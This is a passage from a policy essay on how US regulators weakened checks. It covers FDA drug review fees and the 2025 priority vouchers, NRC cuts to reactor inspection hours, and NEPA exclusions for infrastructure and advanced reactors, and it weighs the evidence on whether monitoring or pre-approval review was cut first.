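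"Everything else" covers food, cosmetics, veterinary medicines and medical devices as well as the monitoring of drugs after approval, and GAO gives no separate count for drug monitoring. The category also includes some pre-approval work, since the drug fees did not fund the staff who reviewed generic medicines and new heart valves. The staff figures are therefore weak evidence that monitoring was cut first. They do show that work without fees or a legal minimum shrank, both before and after approval.

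Reviewers came under strain too. The 1997 renewal added time limits for meeting drug companies and writing up the minutes. Reviewers estimated that a full meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and the FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in 2001. Training suffered because no deadline applied to it. The agency recommended about 20 days of training and professional development a year, but reviewers of biological products got about 12. Many reviewers also left. Statisticians left the FDA at a rate of 14.1 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

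### Safety work that fees could not fund

For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't use the fees to track the side effects of drugs already on the market or to oversee companies' plans for managing their risks. It had to pay for that work from the ordinary budget, in competition with food inspections and pay rises.

The 2002 renewal relaxed the restriction for newly approved drugs. The FDA could now spend fees on carrying out risk management plans during a drug's first two years on the market, and on surveillance over three years for drugs that needed more than an ordinary warning label. It planned to hire 100 people and spend about $71 million over five years, compared with the $332 million it expected to spend on reviews in 2002 alone. The drug industry's trade associations supported the change. That fits the theory that companies will accept monitoring in return for speed, although they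 had already had faster reviews for ten years.

FDA officials considered the first few years after approval the most important because most side effects had historically appeared in the first two or three. But of the 14 drugs GAO listed as withdrawn from the US market for safety reasons between 1992 and 2001, five were withdrawn more than three years after approval. The allergy drug Seldane had been on sale for 13 years when it was withdrawn in 1998, and the appetite suppressant Pondimin for 24 years when it was withdrawn in 1997.

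In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had raised the risk of heart attacks in millions of users. When Congress renewed the fee law in 2007, it removed the time limit on using fees for safety monitoring, so they could pay for it throughout a drug's life. It also let the FDA order safety studies after approval. Such an order doesn't guarantee that a company will finish on time, and confirmatory trials of some drugs have been late. Congress renewed the fees in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the current law expires in September 2027.

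### Did more drugs have to be withdrawn?

GAO also checked whether dangerous drugs had got through more often under the faster system. In the eight years before the law, the FDA approved 193 drugs with new active ingredients, and six of them (3.1 percent) later left the market for safety reasons. In the following eight years it approved 259, and nine (3.5 percent) later left the market for safety reasons. At the old rate there would have been eight, one fewer than the actual number.

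The increase is larger when shorter periods are compared. The withdrawal rate was 1.6 percent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.3 percent for those approved from 1997 to 2000, after Congress tightened the deadlines. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to mean much. GAO agreed that small numbers could affect the rates, but replied that both comparisons showed an increase.

The FDA's argument was stronger. The percentages represent two withdrawals among 128 drugs and seven among 131. If the nine withdrawals had been split between the groups by chance, the later group would have had seven or more about one time in ten. GAO's figures also imply a withdrawal rate of 4.4 percent for drugs approved from 1985 to 1988, before any of these deadlines existed.

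The true increase could be larger or smaller than it appears. Drugs approved in 1999 or 2000 had not been in use for long when GAO made its count, so there had been little time for problems to emerge. On the other hand, new drugs were increasingly reaching Americans first, so side effects that doctors abroad might once have discovered now appeared in the United States. Withdrawals also depend on whether other treatments are available. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports because doctors had alternatives. A low withdrawal rate may also just reflect poor monitoring.

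### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025, the FDA under Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which offers selected drugs a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug must serve at least one of five national priorities. These include responding to public health crises and meeting unmet medical needs, but also lowering prices and moving drug manufacturing to the United States.

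Some of the time saved comes from counting the review period from a later date. FDA's *FAQs* ask companies to send manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the full application, or 120 days if inspectors are likely to need to travel abroad. A decision takes at least three to four months from that first submission, which is still very fast. A council of senior officials discusses the application with the reviewers and makes a recommendation, but the FDA centre responsible for the product decides.

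The FDA's main argument in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* is that these drugs must meet the same standards of safety and effectiveness as any other, and that patients simply get them sooner. Neither document mentions extra monitoring after approval, so the programme doesn't look like a bargain in which companies accept such monitoring in exchange for a shorter review.

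Critics objected to the choice of drugs as well as the pace. The health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch called the programme "the worst of both worlds" (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). She saw a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes. Peter Lurie, a former FDA executive, complained that political appointees had too much control over reviews and that the compressed timelines put consumers at risk. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). Drug industry groups were friendlier but still wanted more transparency, and asked how the pilot would become a permanent programme (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

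McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The vouchers may not explain all of the time saved. One of the 12, a drug for pancreatic cancer, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs do under existing procedures, which supports Lynch's point. It is too early to judge safety, because the first approval came on 9 December 2025 and side effects often take two or three years to emerge.

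The programme's status is disputed. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026, citing internal documents and six sources, that the FDA had shelved it, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council is dormant. Companies can still apply, but their applications don't advance. The health department says that the pilot is ongoing and that the FDA is using comments from a June public hearing to improve it. Both statements can be true if "ongoing" means only that nobody has formally ended the pilot. Career scientists again control the review timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme, so something like the ordinary pre-approval check seems to have returned.

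Because Congress never voted on the vouchers, Makary could start the programme quickly, and it stalled just as quickly after he left. Critics doubted that it had a legal basis. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA also appears to have paused publication of the letters explaining why it hasn't approved a drug. Those letters had let outsiders see what reviewers were finding.

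*The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner in December 2026, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. We can't tell from the total number of vacancies whether reviews or monitoring lost more staff. But if reviews still have the kind of legal protection they had in the 1990s, safety monitoring jobs are probably easier to leave empty than review jobs.

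## Nuclear reactors: faster licences and fewer inspection hours

Reductions in monitoring are easier to measure in nuclear power than at the FDA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States, estimates how many hours its inspectors should spend at each plant. In 2026 its commissioners voted to cut those hours by more than a third, while the agency was rewriting its rules to license new reactors faster. They argued that plants have become safer and that many inspections find little, though both would also be true if the inspections were preventing most of the problems.

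### Licensing a reactor and inspecting it

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) describes three routes to a reactor licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The oldest requires a company to get a permit to build the reactor and later a licence to run it. The second grants both at once. The NRC completed the third in March 2026 for advanced designs, which fit badly into rules for water-cooled reactors. NRC staff review the reactor's safety and environmental effects, the expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examines the application, and a hearing is mandatory. The NRC bills applicants for its reviews by the hour.

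Every operating nuclear plant receives the same baseline inspection. At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Inspectors grade their findings by importance for safety. A green finding has very low significance, a white one has low to moderate significance, and yellow and red ones are more serious. Operators must also fix minor problems, which rank below green, but the NRC doesn't normally document them as findings. Operators also report figures on their own performance, including the number of scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns.

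### The Kemeny report and the inspections that followed

In the 1960s, the licensing and inspection caseload of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. Congress later split the agency so that the new NRC would regulate nuclear power without also promoting it. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter asked a commission to investigate, and its findings, known as the Kemeny report, criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety.

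The NRC responded by stationing resident inspectors at every plant and tightening its requirements for operators. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Plant operators complained that the stream of new orders distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1997, however, Congress's auditors faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. A year later, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most important risks.

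The NRC then replaced its inspection system with the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000 and ranks problems by risk. Both the industry and a former nuclear safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, praised the change. The reform didn't reduce inspection for long, if at all. The new programme started at about 2,165 hours per plant per year. Crowell, one of the five current commissioners, notes in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the figure rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling back to about 2,000.

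### Deadlines for licences but not for inspections

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with bipartisan support. The act directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and called for a report on improving inspections. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

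The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may continue. Caps on the fees it can charge applicants enforce these deadlines. If the cap were $10 million and a review took $12 million of staff time, the NRC couldn't bill the applicant for the last $2 million. The order also requires staff cuts, although it allows some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, to grow. It sets no deadline or minimum for inspections, and requires the NRC to revise inspections to reduce "unnecessary burdens". These instructions give the NRC more to gain from approvals than from monitoring.

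In their decision of 25 March 2026, the commissioners asked for a plan to let regional inspectors work on licensing "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing" (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The multitask model predicts this movement of staff, but here the commissioners ordered it instead of letting it happen. Crowell doubted that inspectors and licensing staff can easily replace each other after brief training. He also cited the lesson of Three Mile Island and warned that a serious event at an existing plant would abruptly halt licensing.

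### What the staff proposed and what the commissioners adopted

The NRC staff had set out their plan in February in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The hours are annual averages for a typical plant with two reactors.

| Inspection area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
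| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Operators' handling of problems, follow-up of events, checks on reported figures | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

(The shares follow from the hours. The staff's paper gives 36 percent for radiation protection and 49 percent for the fifth row.)

The commissioners approved most of this but made two changes. Regional engineers had been spending an average of 280 hours a year at each plant, looking for problems such as hidden design faults. The staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners decided to hold it only every three years, or about 58 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. Engineering inspection hours therefore fall by 79 percent.

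The staff wanted to abolish the regular team visit that examines how well operators find and correct their own problems. *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that outsiders bring a fresh perspective that resident inspectors can't. In their second change, the commissioners kept the visit but cut the team from four people to two and the frequency from every two years to every three. The visit will take about 35 hours a year.

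If the staff's lower estimate for security is right, the two changes bring the total down to about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 percent. The NRC (2026) still gave the reduction as 38 percent when it announced the vote. Measured from the peak of nearly 2,400 hours, the cut is about half. But the old total is based on an average number of checks and the new one on the minimum, so inspectors may do more than 1,163 hours. Since July 2025, they have had instructions to aim for the minimum.

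### Mock attacks run by plant operators

The commissioners covered security in a second memo, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 2 April. It replaces eight of the eleven security inspection procedures with two new ones and reduces cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff had estimated that their own version of the plan would cut security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. After the vote, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimated that the new programme would use about half the resources of the old one.

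The most disputed change concerns force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to get past a plant's guards and simulate the destruction of its safety equipment. The staff proposed that the NRC run two exercises during one visit every three years, but the commissioners chose one exercise. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the operator will run the exercise and the NRC will only observe. The staff must present a plan for the handover by June 2028.

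Lyman (2026), director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the staff hadn't even offered the commissioners this option. By 1998, he recalls, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and the guards at 27 of them had failed to stop the mock attackers, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made that politically impossible, and in 2005 Congress required the NRC to conduct evaluations with such exercises at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest. Lyman considers the new arrangement legally dubious. He says that between 5 and 10 percent of plants still fail each year.

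Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said the NRC would still choose the target, and that operators' knowledge of their plants would make the exercises more realistic. The NRC will also stop calling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective", because its staff think these labels made plants try to win the exercise instead of learning from it. A failed exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself.

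### Checks on new reactors in the same period

The NRC was also weakening pre-approval checks. In April 2026 it adopted a generic environmental impact statement for licensing of new nuclear reactors (2026). If a project meets certain conditions, the NRC can now rely on general findings about environmental effects common to many new reactors, instead of assessing those effects again. That month the commissioners also acted on a final rule that makes the mandatory hearing more flexible, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2025 Commission Papers*.

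Executive Order 14300 asked for more. It told the NRC to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and to have it concentrate on novel issues. If the Defense or Energy Department has already tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC is to review only the risks that the earlier tests didn't address. (The Energy Department, for its part, exempted some test reactors from detailed environmental review.)

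Other changes were still proposals in mid-2026, including a broad revision of the licensing rules and a lighter environmental review. Attorneys general from California and other states objected to the lighter review, noting that the NRC had called the existing one "more thorough".

The licensing changes come without a figure comparable to inspection hours, so it is hard to say whether inspections or licensing reviews were cut more. Inspectors began aiming for the minimum in July 2025, about nine months before the decisions on hearings and environmental findings. Inspections probably changed first partly because many licensing requirements are in regulations, which take longer to change than the internal manuals that set out the inspection programme. The programme has since become even easier to change. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*,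 an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the staff can now revise it without a vote unless a majority of commissioners asks for one. They may announce a revision in a note that the NRC doesn't always publish.

The nuclear case gives some support to both accounts of why checks weaken. Moving inspectors to licensing work fits the neglected-work account. The industry had also asked for lighter inspections, as the lobbying account predicts for established firms.

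### The case for fewer inspections

The staff's main evidence is 25 years of improving performance. The annual number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent. Since 2020 there have been roughly half as many scrams a year as in the programme's first five years. The average number of findings worse than green each year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* attributes part of the improvement to equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

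The staff also looked at how many findings each inspection produced per hour. Over ten years, inspections of how operators handle problems led to 972 findings, the most of any procedure. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the special team visits. Large engineering inspections were hard to schedule, and repeating them in areas already examined brought diminishing returns. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that each plant will keep its two resident inspectors and that operators must still correct every violation. The commissioners said the staff could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly.

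The improvement in performance is a good reason to reconsider inspection hours. Suppose a plant would have 10 problems a year without inspection, better equipment cuts that to 5, and inspection prevents 80 percent of them in either case. The same hours now prevent 4 problems a year instead of 8, so a regulator with other urgent work could sensibly spend fewer hours there.

### The case against

An unnamed NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", and called some of it significant (Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but expected inspectors to miss things and more staff to leave. Stephen Burns, a former NRC commissioner, said a reduction could be reasonable if the agency checked its effects carefully.

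In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) objected to judging engineering inspections by how serious their findings are. The inspections are designed to catch equipment before it fails, so most findings are minor. Their importance becomes clear only in an emergency, when a pump that has stood idle for years has to start. Marzano and Crowell wanted an engineering inspection every year. Weaver wanted to keep it annual for two years, but the commissioners moved it to every three years.

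The disadvantages the staff list include missing some hidden faults and noticing declining safety later. Crowell mentions one such fault, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel by 2002. The 2026 changes reduce the hours for checking boric acid corrosion, partly because the industry now performs well.

Marzano also warned that the changes together leave more of the finding and correcting of faults to the operators. In 2025 the NRC's enforcement office had also proposed sending minor technical concerns reported to the agency straight to the operator, without a formal investigation.

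### Why few findings are weak evidence

Two plants could each have 2 visible problems a year even though inspection prevents 8 problems at the first and none at the second. Without inspection, the first would have 10 problems and the second would have 2. In general, the number of visible problems is N × (1 − p), where N is the number that would arise without inspection and p is the share that inspection prevents, so the visible number alone can't determine both N and p.

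| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems a year without inspection | 10 | 2 |
| Prevented by full inspection | 8 | 0 |
| Visible with full inspection | 2 | 2 |
| Prevented after a 40 percent cut | 4.8 | 0 |
| Visible after a 40 percent cut | 5.2 | 2 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that prevention falls in proportion to inspection hours. The first plant will do better than estimated there if the NRC has cut the least useful hours, as it intends, but it could do worse if the change removes the few visits that made the operator careful.

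Counting findings per hour doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who expects an inspection may make repairs beforehand. The inspector then finds nothing, and the visit looks like a waste of time. The number of findings also depends on how much inspectors look. Findings fell to their lowest point in 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted inspections, and they rose again as inspections recovered. The number of problems revealed by failures rather than by inspectors changed less over the same period.

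Those failures are therefore better evidence than inspectors' findings. The NRC could best use them by cutting inspections at half the plants, chosen at random, and keeping the old programme at the others for a few years. If the 25 plants in each group were like the first plant, the NRC would expect about 130 visible problems a year in the group with fewer inspections and 50 in the other. If they were like the second plant, it would expect 50 in each group.

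This works only for fairly common problems. If the problems were twenty times rarer, the two groups of plants would have about six and three a year, and chance alone would split nine events at least that unevenly about half the time. The NRC can't wait for serious accidents before judging whether it has cut too much, so it needs good records of small faults.

Until now, an inspector could document a green finding for a fault that might have caused trouble later. Under the new rules, the fault will generally need to have had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system out of service, so the number of green findings will fall even at plants where nothing has changed. The commissioners also cancelled a review, due after January 2027, of how well the existing engineering inspections worked.

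Even without an experiment, the NRC could check whether failures later rose more at plants that lost many inspections in 2020 than at plants that lost few. It could also send a full, old-style inspection team to a few randomly chosen plants each year, and record how long each fault had existed and whether the operator knew about it. If the faults got older from year to year, the lighter programme would be missing faults that the old one caught.

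A plant that nobody has attacked may have excellent guards or may just have been lucky. Force-on-force exercises can help show which, because they test the guards directly with a mock attack. The results will be less useful for this once operators run the exercises and the NRC no longer labels the outcomes.

Crowell asked the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators they would watch and which results would indicate harm. The commissioners' decision doesn't include that request, but it orders several later reviews. One will examine the new engineering inspections after 24 months, when a third of the plants may not have had one yet. Another is due in December 2028. The NRC will depend partly on figures that operators report to notice a decline before then. The 2026 changes abolish the separate inspection that verified those figures, though other procedures will cover parts of it.

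## Infrastructure permits: exempting whole classes of project from review

When governments wanted roads, pipelines and mines approved faster, they first cut the review that comes before approval. At US nuclear plants, by contrast, the clearest loss was in inspection hours. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they build, fund or permit it, though they needn't choose the least harmful option. Since 2023, Congress and the Trump administration have made these studies shorter, and agencies have exempted more kinds of project from them. Monitoring after approval, which had never been extensive, also lost legal protection, mostly as a side effect.

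### Three levels of review

Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*, a guide from the university's environmental law programme, describes the three levels of environmental review. The lightest, the categorical exclusion, covers classes of project that normally have no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether a project's effects would be significant. An environmental impact statement examines the effects and alternatives in depth, and can take years.

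Suppose a state wants federal money to widen a road. The federal agency first looks for an exclusion that covers road widening. If it finds one, it checks for "extraordinary circumstances", such as a rare plant beside the road, and if there are none the review ends. Otherwise the agency usually writes an assessment. If it then expects significant effects, it writes a full statement. If not, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the work can start. If a project is obviously harmful, the agency can skip the assessment and go straight to the full statement.

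An agency can also avoid a full statement by promising mitigation, or measures to reduce the harm or compensate for it. If the wider road would destroy a wetland, the state might promise to create another one nearby, and the agency could then find that the remaining effects are insignificant. *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011), issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, accepts this practice if the agency has the legal authority to secure the mitigation and expects to have the money. Because the promise replaces the study, it matters a good deal whether the state actually creates the second wetland.

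In 2014, Congress's auditors cited an official estimate that about 95 percent of reviews were exclusions, less than 5 percent were assessments and less than 1 percent were full statements. Full statements cover many of the largest projects.

### Page limits, deadlines and the end of the common rules

In 2023 Congress wrote limits into the law that the first Trump administration had introduced by regulation.

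| Level of review | Page limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | 75 | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects | 2 years |

Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limits, and an agency can extend a deadline. Since July 2025, developers have been able to halve the deadlines by paying 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing or overseeing the document. *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes this option and reports that several agencies have told their staff to stop at the deadline even if the document is incomplete, unless the analysis is "inadequate". As with drug reviews, an agency can meet such a deadline by doing the same check less thoroughly.

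In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued environmental review rules that bound every federal agency. President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind them in January 2025. The council withdrew the rules effective 11 April 2025 and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that without the order it had no power to bind other agencies. Between those two dates, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies and complained that fear of lawsuits had produced ever longer environmental impact statements. The statement in that case, for an 88-mile railway in Utah, ran to more than 3,600 pages.

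Agencies then replaced most of their own binding rules with guidance. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most procedures into a handbook, which the department can change more quickly. Beveridge & Diamond observe that agencies kept binding rules on the subjects most useful to developers, including exclusions and emergency procedures. Public comment also became less secure. All the earlier government-wide rules required agencies to publish draft statements and invite comments, but the council's new template makes publishing a draft optional (Martin and Perls, *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*, 2025).

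Exclusions also became easier to use. Interior's offices may now combine several to cover one project made up of smaller parts, and may rely on another agency's decision that an exclusion applies. The department also dropped three of the extraordinary circumstances that used to rule out an exclusion, including highly controversial environmental effects and possible violations of environmental law. Interior argued that people had misread the first as covering any controversy, and that officials should consider possible violations when they decide on the project itself. Both arguments are reasonable, but agencies now have fewer grounds for a closer review.

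### The exclusion for advanced reactors

On 2 February 2026, the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) extended this treatment to the siting, construction, operation and dismantling of advanced reactors. Its immediate use was for test reactors, but it also covers reactors that produce power or industrial heat. The department must find that a reactor's design, fuel and operating plans "reduce sufficiently" the risk of harmful releases beyond the site, and that the developer can manage the waste under existing rules. The exclusion took effect on publication, and the public had until 4 March to comment. Before 2025, agencies normally took comments before an exclusion took effect.

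In a supporting record with the same title, the Department of Energy (2026) listed earlier reviews of similar reactors. Since 2021, federal agencies had completed five assessments and two full statements, and none had predicted significant harm. These findings are a fair reason to expect the same result from the next review, but they were forecasts written before the reactors ran. The department also mentions later operating experience from an older test reactor that restarted in 2017, and reports that the conclusions of that reactor's assessment remain valid.

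The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, objected that this exclusion had no objective limit, such as a maximum number of acres, while the department's older ones did. Such a limit lets an official decide quickly whether a project qualifies. Without one, the official must first judge whether the reactor is safe enough, which is much of what an assessment would have examined in public.

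The Department of Energy's seven-page decision, *Valar Ward250 Research Reactor* (2026), shows how the exclusion works in practice. It covers a small gas-cooled reactor in Utah that will run for about a year and produce 250 kilowatts of heat, roughly a ten-thousandth of the output of a large commercial reactor. The department concluded that even in the worst accident it considered, radiation doses off the site would stay well below its limits. The decision, signed on 22 April 2026, describes construction partly in the past tense, which may be careless drafting or may mean that work began before the check was finished.

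Other exclusions are easier to defend. A Department of Energy *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2026) allows the company Aalo Atomics to test a reactor core at no more than 10 watts inside an existing building.

Boise State Public Radio's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) quotes Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, who considered the exclusion appropriate for some of the test reactors. Lyman, the critic of the nuclear security changes, replied that the designs needed more scrutiny because they had existed mainly on paper. The department had also weakened its internal rules for these reactors without telling the public. Rules that once required protection of the environment now say that officials may consider avoiding harm "if practical".

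### The case for exemption

A full statement takes nearly three years on average, according to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine. The delay can also harm the environment if the project is a power line that would replace a coal plant.

Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year for electrical substations, and two of them would do significant damage. If each assessment takes a year and costs $200,000, assessing them all costs $20 million and delays 98 harmless substations. If the agency instead excludes substations from assessment unless a quick check finds extraordinary circumstances, it might assess only ten applications and spend $2 million. This system is much better as long as the check catches both harmful projects, which becomes less likely as the list of extraordinary circumstances gets weaker.

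Defenders of exemption also point out that NEPA only requires agencies to study harm, while other laws limit pollution. A factory exempt from environmental review may still need permits for its smoke and waste water, and those permits often require it to measure and report what it releases. Interior relied on the same distinction when it dropped possible law-breaking from its list, reasoning that the laws themselves still apply.

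How much protection this gives depends on the project. The Energy Department found that the Utah reactor needs no permit under the Clean Air Act or the main federal hazardous waste law. The remaining safeguards come largely from the department itself, including a safety analysis and a limit on radiation doses to the public. The department also managed a programme meant to have at least three test reactors running by 4 July 2026, so it was both promoting and regulating them. Congress had set up the NRC to avoid that combination.

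Losing the chance to comment may matter less than it seems. Stein argued that public comments on an impact statement don't help people shape the outcome if the agency is going to reject them anyway. That argument supports improving consultation as much as ending it, but a long impact statement can satisfy the law without changing the project.

### What happens to a promise when there is no full review

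Under the 1978 rules, an agency that completed a full statement had to adopt a monitoring and enforcement programme for any mitigation, "where applicable". This requirement applied to fewer than one review in a hundred. In other cases, the agency could monitor and was advised to do so "in important cases", but it was not required to.

The 2011 guidance tried to extend monitoring to the mitigation promises that had let agencies avoid a full statement. It recommended checking whether the developer had carried out the mitigation and whether it worked. For example, a road builder might dig a replacement wetland on time and then find that nothing lives in it. The guidance wasn't legally binding. A 2024 revision of the rules required a monitoring and compliance plan for mitigation that a decision relied on. It also let agencies build mitigation into an exclusion, as Harvard EELP notes. A federal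 court struck the revision down in February 2025, about seven months after it took effect.

The government-wide monitoring duty ended when the council withdrew its rules that April. Some of it remains in individual agencies' guidance. Interior's handbook requires a finding of no significant impact to list the mitigation measures that justify it and the "mechanisms to ensure their implementation". Commenters asked for more detail about mitigation, but the department preferred to leave its officials discretion. It also stressed that NEPA alone gives it no power to make a developer carry out mitigation.

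In 2011 the council cited the Army as a model because its regulations made promised mitigation compulsory and provided for monitoring. In July 2025 the Army, Navy and Air Force replaced their regulations with guidance for the whole Defense Department, according to Harvard EELP's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, removed a reporting rule the same month. Under that rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation and monitoring* (1988), its district commanders had to report on the progress of required mitigation to any member of the public who asked.

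An exclusion usually leaves even less to monitor, because the agency writes no detailed forecast and often records no promises. The decision on the Utah reactor does list mitigation, but most of it is features of the design and site, such as cooling that works without electricity. Instruments will continuously monitor the fuel for leaks and shut the reactor down if they detect one. This monitoring is valuable, but the decision doesn't require anyone to publish the readings or compare them with the department's forecasts. Similarly, a narrower definition of a risky system in an AI law could remove both a test before release and the duties that depended on it.

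This case therefore counts against the idea that monitoring always goes first. The reformers said they wanted to reduce delay before approval, and they cut the pre-approval check openly, by law and regulation. The government-wide monitoring duty disappeared on the same day as the government-wide rules for reviews. The lobbying account explains well why the reformers chose this target, and it also explains why agencies kept binding rules where developers wanted certainty. It also predicts that developers would have to accept more monitoring in exchange, but there is little sign of this in the new US procedures.

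### How often anyone checked

Even under the old rules, agencies seldom found out whether their forecasts had come true. The 2011 guidance quotes participants at a regional meeting who said that those responsible for monitoring mitigation were "rarely identified or easily held accountable". The few researchers who went back to finished projects found much to support this opinion.

In 1987 the political scientist Paul Culhane published a study of 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, partly because so many were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, a statement that a dam "may affect" fish is consistent with any outcome. Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian impact statements, published in 1991, covered only testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, where 100 percent would mean that the prediction matched the outcome. Where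 the damage was worse than predicted, the average was 33 percent. Both studies could use only projects that had data, and the others may have gone worse.

Congress's auditors measured the follow-up itself in 2005. They examined 152 permits for which the Army Corps had required developers to make up for damage to wetlands. The Corps had asked for monitoring reports on 89 of them, but only 21 of those 89 files, or 24 percent, showed that a report had arrived. Only 15 percent of the 152 files contained evidence of an inspection. These permits come under the Clean Water Act, which gives the Corps more power than NEPA does, so promises made under NEPA alone probably fared no better. (Some reports may have arrived and got lost, which isn't much more reassuring.)

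Deleting a monitoring duty that agencies often neglected may change little in practice. Because of that neglect, we also can't infer from this case whether governments would protect a monitoring programme that worked.

### The exclusion for the Macondo well

The best-known use of a categorical exclusion was for BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's exploration plan on 6 April 2009. It used an exclusion that covered most drilling plans in the central and western Gulf. The exclusion had an exception for "relatively untested deep water", but officials didn't apply that exception to Macondo, which was under about 1,500 metres of water.

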